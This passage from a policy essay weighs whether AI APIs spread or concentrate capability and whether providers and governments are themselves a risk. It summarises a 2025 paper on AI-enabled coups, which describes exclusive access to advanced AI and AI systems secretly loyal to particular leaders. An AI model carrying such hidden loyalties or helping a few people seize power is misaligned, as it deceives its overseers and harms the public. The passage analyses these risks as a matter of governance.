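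Logs have a similar limit. Anthropic used them to work out who had probably been copying Claude, and they could support penalties or a blacklisting, but a provider cannot use them to take back answers it has already given. They are most useful against a customer who expects to need the provider again.

One reply to the concentration argument is that APIs spread capability instead. The turbine company can adapt a model with 2.8 trillion weights for $480, on chips it could not buy, but so can thousands of its competitors. If everyone can buy the same service, buying it gives nobody an advantage. An actor gets ahead only by having something the others lack, such as better data, more skilled engineers or enough money for tens of thousands of chips. APIs probably reduce the gap between small and large companies in everyday uses of AI, while large leases increase the gap between the few developers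 who can afford them and everyone else. The concentration argument is therefore right only about customers who bring scarce resources of their own.

### Concentration in the provider

The provider may also be a risk, although all these replies are based on the assumption that the customer is the one to worry about and the provider is the safeguard. The provider has the chips, the weights and the records of what its customers ask, and it can use its best model before selling it or without ever selling it. The provider may notice when a customer misuses an API, but if its own leaders misuse the model, their employees may be the only people in a position to notice.

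*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, examines an extreme version of this. It argues that anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who could refuse, and that sufficiently advanced AI could do those people's work. One danger it describes is exclusive access, in which a few company leaders or heads of government can use AI for cyberattacks, weapons design, strategy or persuasion at a level nobody else can match. Another is AI systems that are loyal to particular leaders, openly or in secret. The paper recommends countering exclusive access by giving several independent groups access to the same capabilities and being open about what the systems can do.

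On this view a widely sold API is a protection, because opponents, journalists and other parts of government can use what the leaders use, and restricting the API removes some of that protection. In June 2026 officials chose which American institutions could regain access to Mythos 5 after the shutdown. When Claude runs on the Pentagon's own systems, Anthropic cannot see what officials ask it to do. These cases show that a government can decide quite quickly who gets to use a leading model, and can use one without the developer watching. Officials had ordinary security reasons for both arrangements, and neither resembles a coup.

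The danger of exclusive access depends mainly on how far ahead the exclusive model is. If the lead is about four months, as it was for closed models over downloadable ones in early 2026, rivals can soon defend themselves with a similar model. Davidson and colleagues are most concerned about a future in which AI does most AI research and the leading project gains a large lead within months. Their argument is much weaker if that doesn't happen, or if several companies reach that stage together.

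The two worries call for somewhat different policies. Shared records and identity checks make it harder for a customer to build up capability unnoticed, but they also give providers and governments more information about everyone else. Providers and governments would gain a great deal of power from a shared record of what people ask their models, but little from a shared list of large leases that included only the customer, the number of chips and the hours.
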